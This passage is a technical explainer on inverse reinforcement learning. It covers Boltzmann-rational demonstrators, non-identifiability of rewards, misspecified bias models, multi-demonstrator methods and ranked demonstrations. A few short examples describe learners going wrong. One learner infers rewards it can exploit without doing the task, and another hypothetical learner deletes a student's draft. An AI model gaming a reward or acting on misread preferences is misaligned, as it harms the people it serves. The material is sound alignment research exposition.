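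The 2008 method needs a correction when actions have random results. Gleave and Toyer explain that maximising the randomness of entire trajectories favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Maximum causal entropy IRL corrects this by counting only the randomness in the demonstrator's own choices. In 2022 they described it as the most popular formulation of IRL and reported that it had scaled to tasks such as simulated robot control, whereas Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple environments.

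### The demonstrator is still optimal for something

A Boltzmann demonstrator doesn't maximise reward, but does maximise reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus is the entropy of the choice probabilities divided by β, where entropy is:

H(p) = −Σ p_a · ln p_a

Entropy is zero for a commuter who always takes route B and highest (ln 3, or about 1.10) for one who chooses each of the three routes with equal probability.

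The proof takes two lines. Rearranging the Boltzmann formula gives v_a = (ln p_a + ln Z)/β. Now let q be any other way of dividing trips among the routes, and substitute for v_a:

Σ q_a·v_a + H(q)/β = (1/β) · [ln Z − Σ q_a · ln(q_a/p_a)]

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The Boltzmann probabilities p therefore give a higher total of reward and bonus than any other division of trips.

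With soft values, the result extends to whole sequences of decisions, because V_soft already includes the bonuses to come. The feasible-set proof then returns in a slightly different form. No policy beats the demonstrator on fitted return plus bonus, so for any policy π:

predicted gain of π ≤ (demonstrator's entropy − entropy of π) / β

where both entropies are averages over the states each policy visits, weighted in the same way as occupancy. The predicted gain can now be positive, but only if π is less random than the demonstrator, and it can't exceed the demonstrator's entropy divided by β. A demonstrator who never varies has no entropy to give up, and the limit is zero again.

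A learner that keeps the bonus and optimises the fitted reward at the same β therefore reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, so its true gain is zero, as with exact feature matching. If it drops the bonus and optimises the fitted reward alone, it may behave differently from the demonstrator.

Papers don't always make this choice prominent. Villin and colleagues, for example, include the bonus when they measure how far a learned policy falls short, so a learner that eliminated the demonstrator's random errors would score worse than one that reproduced them.

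In their main experiment, Ziebart and colleagues counted any departure from the driver as an error, as the Google Maps test does. They recorded about 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and fitted a reward to a fifth of the usable trips. For each of the other 7,403 trips, they compared the driver's route with the most probable one. The most probable route is the one with the highest fitted reward, so this test does drop the bonus. The two routes overlapped by at least 90% on 53% of trips, against 43% for a model that looked for the fastest route.

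### Predicting a gain from frequencies

Suppose the learner drops the bonus. Under the Q* form, the demonstrator takes actions with higher Q* more often, because the exponential function is increasing. The most frequent action in a state is therefore the one with the highest Q*, which is by definition optimal. So if a reward reproduces the demonstrator's frequencies, its optimal policy is to take the demonstrator's most frequent action in every state. In states that the log covers well, the learner could find that action by counting, without inferring a reward.

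For a single choice, the same rearrangement of the Boltzmann formula gives the size of the predicted gain. Always taking the favourite is worth (ln p_max + ln Z)/β, and the demonstrator's average is (Σ p_a·ln p_a + ln Z)/β. Subtracting one from the other removes ln Z:

predicted gain = (ln p_max + H(p)) / β

Take a commuter who uses one route on 60% of days, another on 30% and the third on 10%. The entropy is 0.898 and ln 0.6 is −0.511, so with β = 1 the predicted gain is 0.387. The formula contains no information about which route is which. With true values of 10, 8 and 2 for A, B and C, three commuters with these frequencies could have very different true gains:

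| Routes taken on 60%, 30% and 10% of days | Predicted gain | Commuter's true average | True value of the favourite | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +0.387 | 8.6 | 10 | +1.4 |
| B, A, C | +0.387 | 8.0 | 8 | 0 |
| C, A, B | +0.387 | 5.0 | 2 | −3.0 |

The commuter in the last row might have a satnav that defaults to C. A learner that assumes random errors would then treat the trips on A and B as errors and remove them, even though the commuter did better on those days.

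Whatever the demonstrator did, the optimality assumption made every predicted gain zero or negative, while the Boltzmann model makes the predicted gain from always taking the demonstrator's most frequent choice zero or positive. That gain is zero when the demonstrator picks evenly among the options, 0.416 for shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, and 0.092 for shares of 98%, 1% and 1%. In each case the sign comes from the model, and the log supplies only the choice frequencies.

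The predicted gain is correct when the model is true. A commuter who really chose by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 would take A on about 88% of days and B on nearly all the rest. The predicted gain and the true gain from always taking A would both be 0.24.

Over many decisions, the gain can also make the learner better than the best demonstration. If a journey has 20 junctions and the commuter takes the best turning at each one 60% of the time, all 20 turnings will be right only once in about 27,000 journeys, so the log may well not contain a perfect journey. A learner that takes the commuter's most frequent turning at every junction will make the perfect journey every time.

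With several decisions, however, the meaning of "favourite" depends on the form of the model. In the three-route example, if the driver takes route 3 on 46% of days and routes 1 and 2 on 27% each, he takes the road shared by routes 1 and 2 on 54% of days. That road is therefore the best choice under the Q* form. Under the soft form, the most frequent complete route is best, which is route 3. Both results come from the same log, which doesn't show whether the driver was choosing turnings or complete routes.

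### Temperature and the size of the gain

The predicted gain of 0.387 depends on setting β to 1, and we can't confirm that choice from the log. In the Boltzmann formula, β and the values appear only as a product, so doubling every value and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The gain calculated from the commuter's frequencies is 3.87 with β = 0.1 and 0.039 with β = 10.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe this ambiguity in terms of stakes. A careful player with little to gain behaves like a careless player with a lot to gain. They study two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but the algebra is the same. They recover both the temperature and the reward by assuming the size of the reward (the length of its weight vector) is known. When they deliberately assumed a size up to ten times too large or too small, the estimated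 temperature was wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights of the features remained accurate.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a fitted reward still ranks policies correctly if the learner assumes the wrong temperature but the demonstrator otherwise follows the maximum causal entropy model. It also proves that this guarantee does not extend to any other kind of mistake in that model.

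The size of the gain matters when changing routes takes effort. A gain of 3.87 may justify learning a new route, but a gain of 0.039 won't. Ramachandran and Amir treat β as a setting that expresses confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. A less confident researcher sets β lower, and halving β doubles the predicted gain. A researcher who starts out believing that the demonstrator is poor will therefore predict a large improvement without any evidence for it from the log.

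A known price can set the scale. Suppose the toll on A rises by £1 and the ratio of A trips to B trips falls by a factor of e^0.5. Then β is 0.5 per pound, and the predicted gain of 0.387/β is about 77p. But this only converts the prediction into money, so the commuter whose favourite is C would still lose by following it.

### When the Boltzmann form is justified

The model is popular largely because it is convenient, but *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives it from conditions on how an agent should choose. The most important condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the relative probability of two actions to depend only on the difference between their values, not on what else is available. Another condition, monotonicity, requires better actions to be more probable.

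With three or more actions, only the exponential form satisfies these conditions. Let ψ(d) be the ratio of the probabilities of two actions whose values differ by d. Suppose the values of actions A and B differ by d₁, and those of B and C by d₂. The ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C must equal the ratio of A to C, so ψ(d₁)·ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β > 0. With only two actions, this constraint doesn't apply, so other forms are possible.

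A second independence condition leads to the entropy bonus. It requires that an action's probability depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable. Pitis acknowledges that this assumption is strong and that much of the derivation depends on it.

Pitis interprets the bonus as the value an agent places on being able to choose instead of having an outcome imposed. An agent with that preference is not making errors when it varies its choices, and it would be worse off without the variation. The derivation also describes how an agent ought to choose, and offers no evidence that commuters or taxi drivers choose this way.

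Economists have a more concrete reason not to call the variation an error. As Rawat and Rust explain, they usually assume that people choose optimally using information the researcher can't see. On this reading, the commuter takes C on days with an errand near C. Under the standard assumption about how such unseen factors vary, the frequencies follow the same Boltzmann formula, and the entropy bonus is the average benefit of suiting the route to the day. A learner that can't see the errands and always drives the favourite loses this benefit. For shares of 60%, 30% and 10% and β = 1, the predicted change is ln 0.6, or −0.51, compared with +0.39 under the random-error reading. Because both readings fit the same frequencies, we can't tell from the log alone which is right.

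Even if the variation is error, the independence condition fails when some options are nearly the same. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann model gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%. A person might well treat them as one option and choose between that and the eleventh response.

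For IRL, the problem runs in the opposite direction. Suppose a commuter divides trips evenly between two equally good roads, and the first road has two almost identical lanes that the log records as separate routes. The shares are then 25%, 25% and 50%. A Boltzmann fit concludes that the second road is better than either lane, and with β = 1 it predicts a gain of 0.35 from always taking it. The true gain is zero. (Grouping similar options before fitting avoids this, but someone has to decide which options are similar.)

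*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the optimality model tolerates no misspecification, whereas the Boltzmann model in its Q* form can recover a reward with the right optimal policies under many kinds of misspecification. The favourite-action rule helps explain the Boltzmann model's tolerance, since the policy will be right as long as the best action in each state is the most frequent one, even if the exact frequencies are wrong. However, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the behavioural model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward itself.

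The case for improving on the demonstrator under the Boltzmann model therefore depends mainly on the assumption that the best action is also the most frequent. This assumption is much weaker than optimality and often plausible. For example, most drivers stop at most red lights. But it is least plausible in situations that people usually get wrong, which is where a better-than-human policy would be most useful.

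### Pooling several demonstrators

If one person's favourite is unreliable, the favourite of a large group may be better. Zhang and colleagues relied on this in their 2024 chess experiments, in which the models inferred no reward but played at a low sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to sum to one. Probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2% at τ = 0.5, and at τ = 0.1 the favourite has 99.9%. In Boltzmann terms, this multiplies β by 1/τ, so lowering τ gradually removes the entropy bonus.

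Zhang and colleagues prove that this beats a single demonstrator who usually answers correctly and otherwise picks at random. It also beats every member of a group in which each person is expert in one area and guesses elsewhere. In both cases the errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, so the right answer is the most common one.

Real chess players came close enough to this that the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played better than those players. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 in some positions. Most of the benefit came from a minority of positions, presumably those where an individual player might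 blunder.

The model with a ceiling of 1500 failed to do the same. Zhang and colleagues looked for the reason by measuring how much players' moves varied in common positions, and found less variety in that model's dataset than in the other two. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player with added noise. If so, 1500-rated players differ from 2000-rated ones mostly in mistakes they share, and a vote doesn't remove shared mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert would.

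Voting treats all demonstrators alike. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, try to estimate how good each one is. Their method, IRLEED, gives demonstrator i a personal reward r + ε_i, where r is the shared true reward and ε_i is that person's bias, and a personal inverse temperature β_i, which they call precision. The demonstrator then follows the soft form of the Boltzmann model for the personal reward. The algorithm repeats three adjustments:

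1. It adjusts each bias ε_i until the model's average features match those of demonstrator i.
2. It adjusts the shared reward r to reduce the mismatch across all demonstrators, giving more weight to the precise ones.
3. It lowers β_i if the model of demonstrator i scores higher on that person's estimated reward than the recorded behaviour does, and raises it if the model scores lower.

The learner then optimises r without any demonstrator's bias. By contrast, Beliaev and Pedarsani show that a standard maximum-entropy fit to the pooled data can only match the average demonstrator.

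They compared IRLEED with inverse soft-Q learning (IQ), the IRL method on which they built it, in two simulated control tasks. Each dataset came from three artificial demonstrators, and a score of 1 equals the best of the three:

| Demonstrators | Cartpole: average demonstrator | Cartpole: IQ | Cartpole: IRLEED | Lunar Lander: average demonstrator | Lunar Lander: IQ | Lunar Lander: IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
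| Noisy and biased | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.55 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Noisy only | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| Biased only | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

IRLEED matched or beat the best demonstrator wherever the data were flawed, which is harder than beating the average demonstrator. IQ also did much better than the average demonstrator on the flawed data. Matching the demonstrations exactly would only have equalled that average, so the fitting presumably smoothed out some of the noise. In a grid world with five demonstrators, IRLEED's policies outperformed those of maximum-entropy IRL by 30% on average.

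Results on harder tasks were more modest. On two Atari games, IRLEED scored 17% higher than IQ with a mixture of human play and play by a trained program. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, IRLEED beat IQ on a mixture of one good, one mediocre and one very poor trajectory, but did worse than when it learned from the good trajectory alone.

Beliaev and Pedarsani say they can't guarantee recovery of the true reward. The data constrain only the sum of the shared reward r and each demonstrator's bias ε_i, so adding something to r and subtracting it from every ε_i fits equally well. The shared reward could even be zero, with each person's bias explaining all of their behaviour. To prevent this, the practical version of the algorithm penalises the square of each bias. This puts the shared reward roughly at the average of the personal rewards, r + ε_i, because the average minimises the squared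 deviations.

IRLEED thus replaces a vote on actions with something like an average of the demonstrators' valuations. Suppose three commuters agree that B is worth 8 and C is worth 2, but value A at 7, 7 and 13. Two of the three prefer B, so a vote would choose B. The average value of A is 9, so the shared reward correctly favours A. If all three value A at 7 because they use the same outdated map, the average is 7 and the learner chooses B. With a single commuter there is nothing to average, so the method can't separate the reward from the bias.

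The simulations suited this assumption well. In the grid world, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each demonstrator's biases independently from a distribution centred on zero, and in the control tasks each bias came from a separate, randomly initialised neural network. Independent biases tend to cancel, but biases probably don't cancel among people who learned to drive in the same city, from the same instructors and with the same satnav.

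## Why behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences

If several demonstrators share a mistake, a learner can't find it by comparing them. Even complete data about one person's behaviour may not be enough. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He called the problem of finding any reasonable approximation to what the person wants "wide open", and very tough even when the person makes fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

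The table predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, so a learner that follows it will copy the person exactly. To do better than the person, the learner has to change some of the entries. Suppose the commuter's table gives route B for every morning of the year, including mornings when the radio recommends A. Changing those entries to A is an improvement if the commuter ignores the radio out of habit, but may be a loss if the commuter likes the view from B. The table is the same in both cases, so the learner cannot use it to decide whether to make the change. Christiano calls the model of mistakes "the main affair" because it determines which parts of the behaviour the learner should discard.

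Ordinary machine learning can't supply this model, because it selects for accurate predictions and the table is already perfectly accurate. Asking what the brain is optimising doesn't help much either. Christiano suspects that any principled answer would be something like reproductive success, and commuters don't want a satnav to pursue that goal.

### One policy, many planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward R takes values between −1 and 1. The planner p maps a reward to a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The learner knows the environment and the person's complete policy π, and a pair is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

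The theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy. The proof uses a planner that returns the observed policy π whatever reward it is given.

Three compatible pairs are especially simple. Let R_π be the reward that gives 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else. Then the following pairs all produce π:

- a fully rational planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, combined with R_π
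- a fully anti-rational planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, combined with −R_π
- an indifferent planner, which returns π regardless, combined with a reward of 0 everywhere

The first three rows of the table below show these pairs for the commuter who drives B every day. The last two rows use a planner that always chooses the second-best option.

| Planner | Values of A, B, C | Predicted gain of A | Predicted gain of C |
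|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best route | 0, 1, 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Picks the worst route | 0, −1, 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Drives B regardless | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the second-best route | 1, 0.8, 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Picks the second-best route | 0.2, 0.8, 1 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

Every row predicts B every day. The fourth row has the true values, divided by ten to fit the permitted range, and the fifth would send the commuter down the worst route. Even someone who knew that the commuter always picks the second-best route couldn't use the log to tell these two rows apart.

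A learner can only partly protect itself by choosing a policy that does tolerably well under all of these rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result showing that, for any policy, some reward makes its shortfall from the best available policy at least half as large as the worst shortfall possible. This is because a policy's shortfalls under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst returns under R, so at least one of them is half of that gap or more. For example, if one of two routes is worth 1 and the other −1, splitting the trips evenly loses an average of 1 per trip whichever route is better, and the largest possible loss is 2.

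IRL also has milder ambiguities. If the learner knows that the demonstrator follows the soft form of the Boltzmann model, then behaviour determines the reward up to what Kang calls a state-dependent potential. For any choice of a number Φ(s) for each state, adding γ · (the average Φ of the next state) − Φ(s) to the reward changes neither the behaviour nor which policies are best in that environment. Rawat and Rust note that experiments in different environments can potentially pin the reward down. But no number of environments would rule out the anti-rational planner. If the commuter were optimal in a hundred cities, a planner that minimises the negated reward would predict the same trips in all of them.

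The opposite reward can come with a plausible planner. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one unlikely pair of tens can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win his money and judge from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and calling is sensible under either.

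Looking at how Alice reached her decision might show whether it was a mistake or a preference, but only if we knew what the symbols in her head stood for. We could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but point out that we already make many assumptions when we interpret other people.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

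A planner that ignores its input looks like a cheat, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has four steps:

1. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that is compatible with the person's policy π.
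2. Add an instruction to apply p to R. The result is a program for π that is only slightly longer.
3. Add a few more lines to turn π into one of the degenerate pairs, for example by making it the fixed output of an indifferent planner.
4. The degenerate pair is therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most c, the length of the added instructions.

The contrived explanations are therefore among the simplest. The same argument applies to the rational and anti-rational pairs, since writing down R_π takes little more than writing down π. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

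A second result concerns the pair we would actually want to find. Put a minus sign in front of both its planner and its reward, and the behaviour stays the same. This costs only a few extra instructions, so the intended pair and its exact opposite have similar complexity. ("Similar" can hide a lot. A prior that halves with every extra bit would favour one pair over another 20 bits longer by about a million to one. But the result doesn't establish which of the two is shorter.)

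Both results assume a programming language in which the added instructions are short. Neither shows that the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this, arguing that a full account of human bias needs a great deal of detail. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and change their minds when someone argues with them. Even someone who rejects the conjecture and thinks the intended pair is quite simple needs a reason to prefer it to its negation.

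Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about planners or rewards, which it can't get from observation. People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes, so they presumably share some assumptions of this kind.

### When ignorance or a long plan looks like a preference

No researcher would build a learner around the anti-rational planner, but a reasonable assumption that is wrong can also make a learner interpret a mistake as a preference, as Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans explain in *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017). If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone repeatedly forgets a password and resets it, the learner may infer that they enjoy resetting passwords. A person who takes a drug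 that doesn't work might believe it works, might have picked up the wrong pill, or might want the side effects.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulate a procrastinator, again named Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task. Working subtracts 1 from her total reward, and finishing adds an unknown amount that shrinks very slightly each day. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. Alice cares about the task but waits until the ninth day to do it.

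After Alice has put off the task for six days, a learner that assumes optimal behaviour plus random noise becomes very confident that the task is worth less to her than the effort. When she finally does it, the estimate returns to roughly where it started, because the learner now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A second learner allows that Alice may give extra weight to immediate costs, and it never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the task. An assistant that acted on the first learner's estimate on day six would presumably help Alice relax rather than do the task.

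The second learner succeeds because its designers included the right bias, and with a different bias it could infer the wrong reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A learner that assumes the student gives too much weight to immediate rewards might instead infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

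A learner can infer the wrong preference from a long plan even when the person makes no mistakes. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model on which the person likes boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but mispredicts two days gets 98% right, so a learner that selects for accuracy will choose the wrong preference. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, under all the standard models of behaviour, a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to can give a reward with the wrong optimal policies.

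A demonstrator may also still be learning the task. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated such a demonstrator in a small grid with 25 possible rewards, each with a starting probability of 4%. When the algorithm treated the demonstrator's behaviour as fixed, the probability of the true reward was barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations. Allowing for learning corrected most of this error, even when the details of the learning rule were wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if we assume only that the demonstrator's average shortfall eventually vanishes, the behaviour generally reveals only the preferred action in each state.

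A bias can even help a learner that knows about it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a grid with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the learner their preference.

### Learning the bias from tasks with known rewards

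If we know what someone is trying to do, we can identify their mistakes. Suppose we pay the commuter to make fifty deliveries as quickly as possible, and the commuter takes B every time although A is faster. This suggests that the commuter takes B out of habit or has a false belief about A, and we could allow for that when interpreting the ordinary commute.

Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated demonstrators in random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the chance of slipping. The twelve kinds also included an optimal demonstrator, and half were noisy versions of the other half. A neural network learned to imitate a demonstrator's planning from 7,000 grids with known rewards. The algorithm then held this planner fixed and searched for the rewards that best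 explained the behaviour in 1,000 other grids.

They also tried to learn the planner and the rewards together, without any known rewards. In one version, they assumed the demonstrator was close to optimal and started the planner as a copy of an optimal one. In another, they made no such assumption. The table shows the true reward the learner earned by planning with its inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum, averaged over all demonstrators. The last column shows how accurately it predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves after the walls changed.

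| Source of the planner | Share of maximum reward | Accuracy of predicted moves |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from grids with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned with the rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Learned with the rewards, no starting assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The version in the last row predicted behaviour best but inferred by far the worst rewards. This directly demonstrates Christiano's point, since anyone choosing among the five versions by predictive accuracy would have chosen the one that earned almost nothing.

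Learning the bias was better on average than assuming the wrong one, but the network was an imprecise planner. For the optimal demonstrator, it earned 86.9% of the maximum, while an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That is true for the six demonstrators without noise, but the exact planner did much worse with most of the noisy ones, and its overall average was 71.9%. These scores are shares of the maximum, so they don't show whether the learner beat its demonstrators.

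In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner, using many tasks for which both behaviour and rewards are known. They prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the resulting policies approach the highest expected return that the observed behaviour allows. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the method came close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator.

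Their harder tests used a simulated robot arm and 1,280 training tasks, each with 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. A score of 1 means being at the goal throughout, and 0 means being no closer than at the start. In one test, the demonstrating arm only reached towards where an object should go, without picking it up. The learner inferred the goal from these gestures and moved the object there, scoring 0.82 against 0.90 for a policy trained on the true reward. In another, the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from its goal. The learner scored 0.93 against 0.96, while three imitation methods (including cloning and GAIL) ended up further from the goal than they had started.

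These true gains over demonstrators with systematic errors depended on the labelled tasks. Neither the optimality assumption nor the Boltzmann model could have produced them. With 80 training tasks and 100 labels for each, the score for the circling arm fell to 0.50, and the score on a version of the task that involved moving an object fell from 0.78 to 0.02. When the labels didn't cover the situations the learner later explored, it sometimes inferred rewards that it could exploit without doing the task.

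Both methods depend on the bias staying the same from one task to the next. Schwarzer and colleagues' guarantee covers only new behaviour drawn from the same distribution as the training behaviour. A learner trained on arms that circle the wrong side would presumably go to the wrong side if shown an arm circling the goal. Shah and colleagues call their version of the assumption strong, and expect people to have different biases in different tasks. The commuter may take B on paid deliveries because of a mistaken belief about A, but take it to work because of the view.

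All the demonstrators in these experiments were simulated. People also perform some tasks with known rewards. In Rawat and Rust's example, winning the game is worth 1 to the serving player and losing it is worth 0, so the player's choice of serves reveals their beliefs about those serves. But we can treat that reward as known because the game has a score, and misjudging a serve may have little to do with misjudging traffic.

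### How much harm a slightly wrong model does

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) begins with a case where a nearly correct model of a person isn't enough to infer their reward. The person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown setting, also between 0 and 1, determines whether they prefer low numbers or high ones. The learner assumes the person follows a Boltzmann model. The real person does, except that when the setting is very close to 0, they have an extremely strong preference for numbers in a tiny interval around 1.

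The learner sees the person choose 1 and infers a setting near 1, although the true setting is near 0, so its error is nearly as large as possible. Yet the interval is so narrow that the two models are almost identical by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Hong and colleagues prove that one can construct such a person for any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any margin of error, as long as the actions are continuous.

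They consider this construction too contrived to matter much in practice, and give a condition that rules it out. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters, with a constant c that measures how sharply it curves. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as a parameter rises, it can't become more attractive again. Under this condition:

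average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) · (average divergence between the person and the model)

Under this condition, halving the model's error halves the upper limit on the reward's error. The condition is plausible for someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla, but it can fail in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which going up is the best move when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

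The bound is also limited to the reward's parameters and does not cover the return of the resulting policy. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small errors in the reward. They also assume that a learner with the right model of the person can identify a single reward from the data.

The larger difficulty is that the divergence on the right-hand side compares the person with the model at the true reward, which isn't available to the learner. For the commuter who takes C on 60% of days because of a satnav default, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and the true values has a divergence of about 4.2, which is a very bad fit. But other values fit the same behaviour exactly, so the divergence the learner can measure is zero.

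Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship with people. Ten volunteers played Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position. The volunteers didn't allow properly for gravity and tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the volunteers and mixed it with a near-optimal policy to produce a range of models. The more of the imitation policy a model contained, the more accurate the estimate of the pad's position was, and small errors in the model never led to a terrible estimate.

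This is encouraging for anyone who already has a way to improve the model. But the experimenters improved theirs by mixing in the volunteers' own behaviour, recorded when the volunteers knew where the pad was. The test also involved only one unknown number, whereas Skalse and Abate reached their pessimistic conclusion about mild errors through a general analysis without that restriction.

### Narrow domains

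Christiano accepts that a simple error model can be close enough in a sufficiently narrow domain, where people are approximately rational. He thinks such a model can work for driving from one point to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have consequences far outside the domain.

A narrow domain can still fail to meet this condition. Lunar Lander is a very narrow task, yet the volunteers crashed in a consistent way. A learner that assumed they were competent pilots who made small random errors would tend to infer that the landing pad was closer to their crash sites than it was.

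Researchers can tell whether a simple error model is close enough only by comparing the inferred reward with a known one. This is possible in games, but the Pittsburgh and Google Maps tests checked only predicted routes. A negated reward, paired with a planner that prefers the lowest-reward routes, would have produced the same predictions.

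## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

One way to distinguish habits from preferences is to ask the commuter, or someone who knows what the commuter wants, to compare recorded trips. If they rank Monday's trip above Tuesday's, that ranking is evidence about the commuter's aims, and the learner can use it without assuming that either trip was the best available.

Brown and colleagues introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX) in 2019. It looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations rank above others. None of the demonstrations has to be good.

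### What one comparison rules out

Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and write μ(τ) for the feature totals of a single trajectory τ. If τ₁ is better than τ₂, then the true weights satisfy:

w_true · (μ(τ₁) − μ(τ₂)) > 0

The weights that pass this test fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Each further comparison adds a boundary, and the learner keeps only the weights on the correct side of every boundary. A reward of zero everywhere, which makes any demonstrator optimal, fails the first comparison because it gives all trajectories the same total reward.

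Suppose the log contains trips on routes B and C, and the commuter ranks B above C. If every route has its own separate value, the ranking puts no limit on the value of A, just as in the toll-tag example.

The learner can learn about A only if the routes share features. Suppose the routes differ only in time, with A taking 11 minutes, B 15 and C 27, and each extra minute lowers a route's value to the commuter by half a point. These times give the true values of 10, 8 and 2. Ranking B above C now implies that longer routes are worse, so every reward that fits the ranking also puts A above B. The learner correctly predicts a gain from a route that nobody has driven.

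Recommending A is correct because the routes differed only in time. If A also has a toll and B and C don't, comparing B with C doesn't constrain the weight on tolls. A learner that leaves that weight at zero will still recommend A, even to a commuter who hates tolls.

Kim and colleagues point out that comparisons can shrink the feasible reward set by adding linear constraints. A smaller set still can't justify beating the demonstrator if the demonstrator's optimality remains one of the constraints, because the demonstrator is then optimal under every remaining reward. If the judge ranks a trip on A above one on B, no reward satisfies all the constraints. The ranking has to replace the optimality assumption or be combined with a looser version of it.

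### How fast random comparisons narrow the choice

In a follow-up to T-REX, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) calculate that k random comparisons leave about 1/2^k of the wrong rewards. Removing x% of them therefore takes:

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

For 99% this gives 6.6, so seven comparisons are enough. Ten remove 99.9%.

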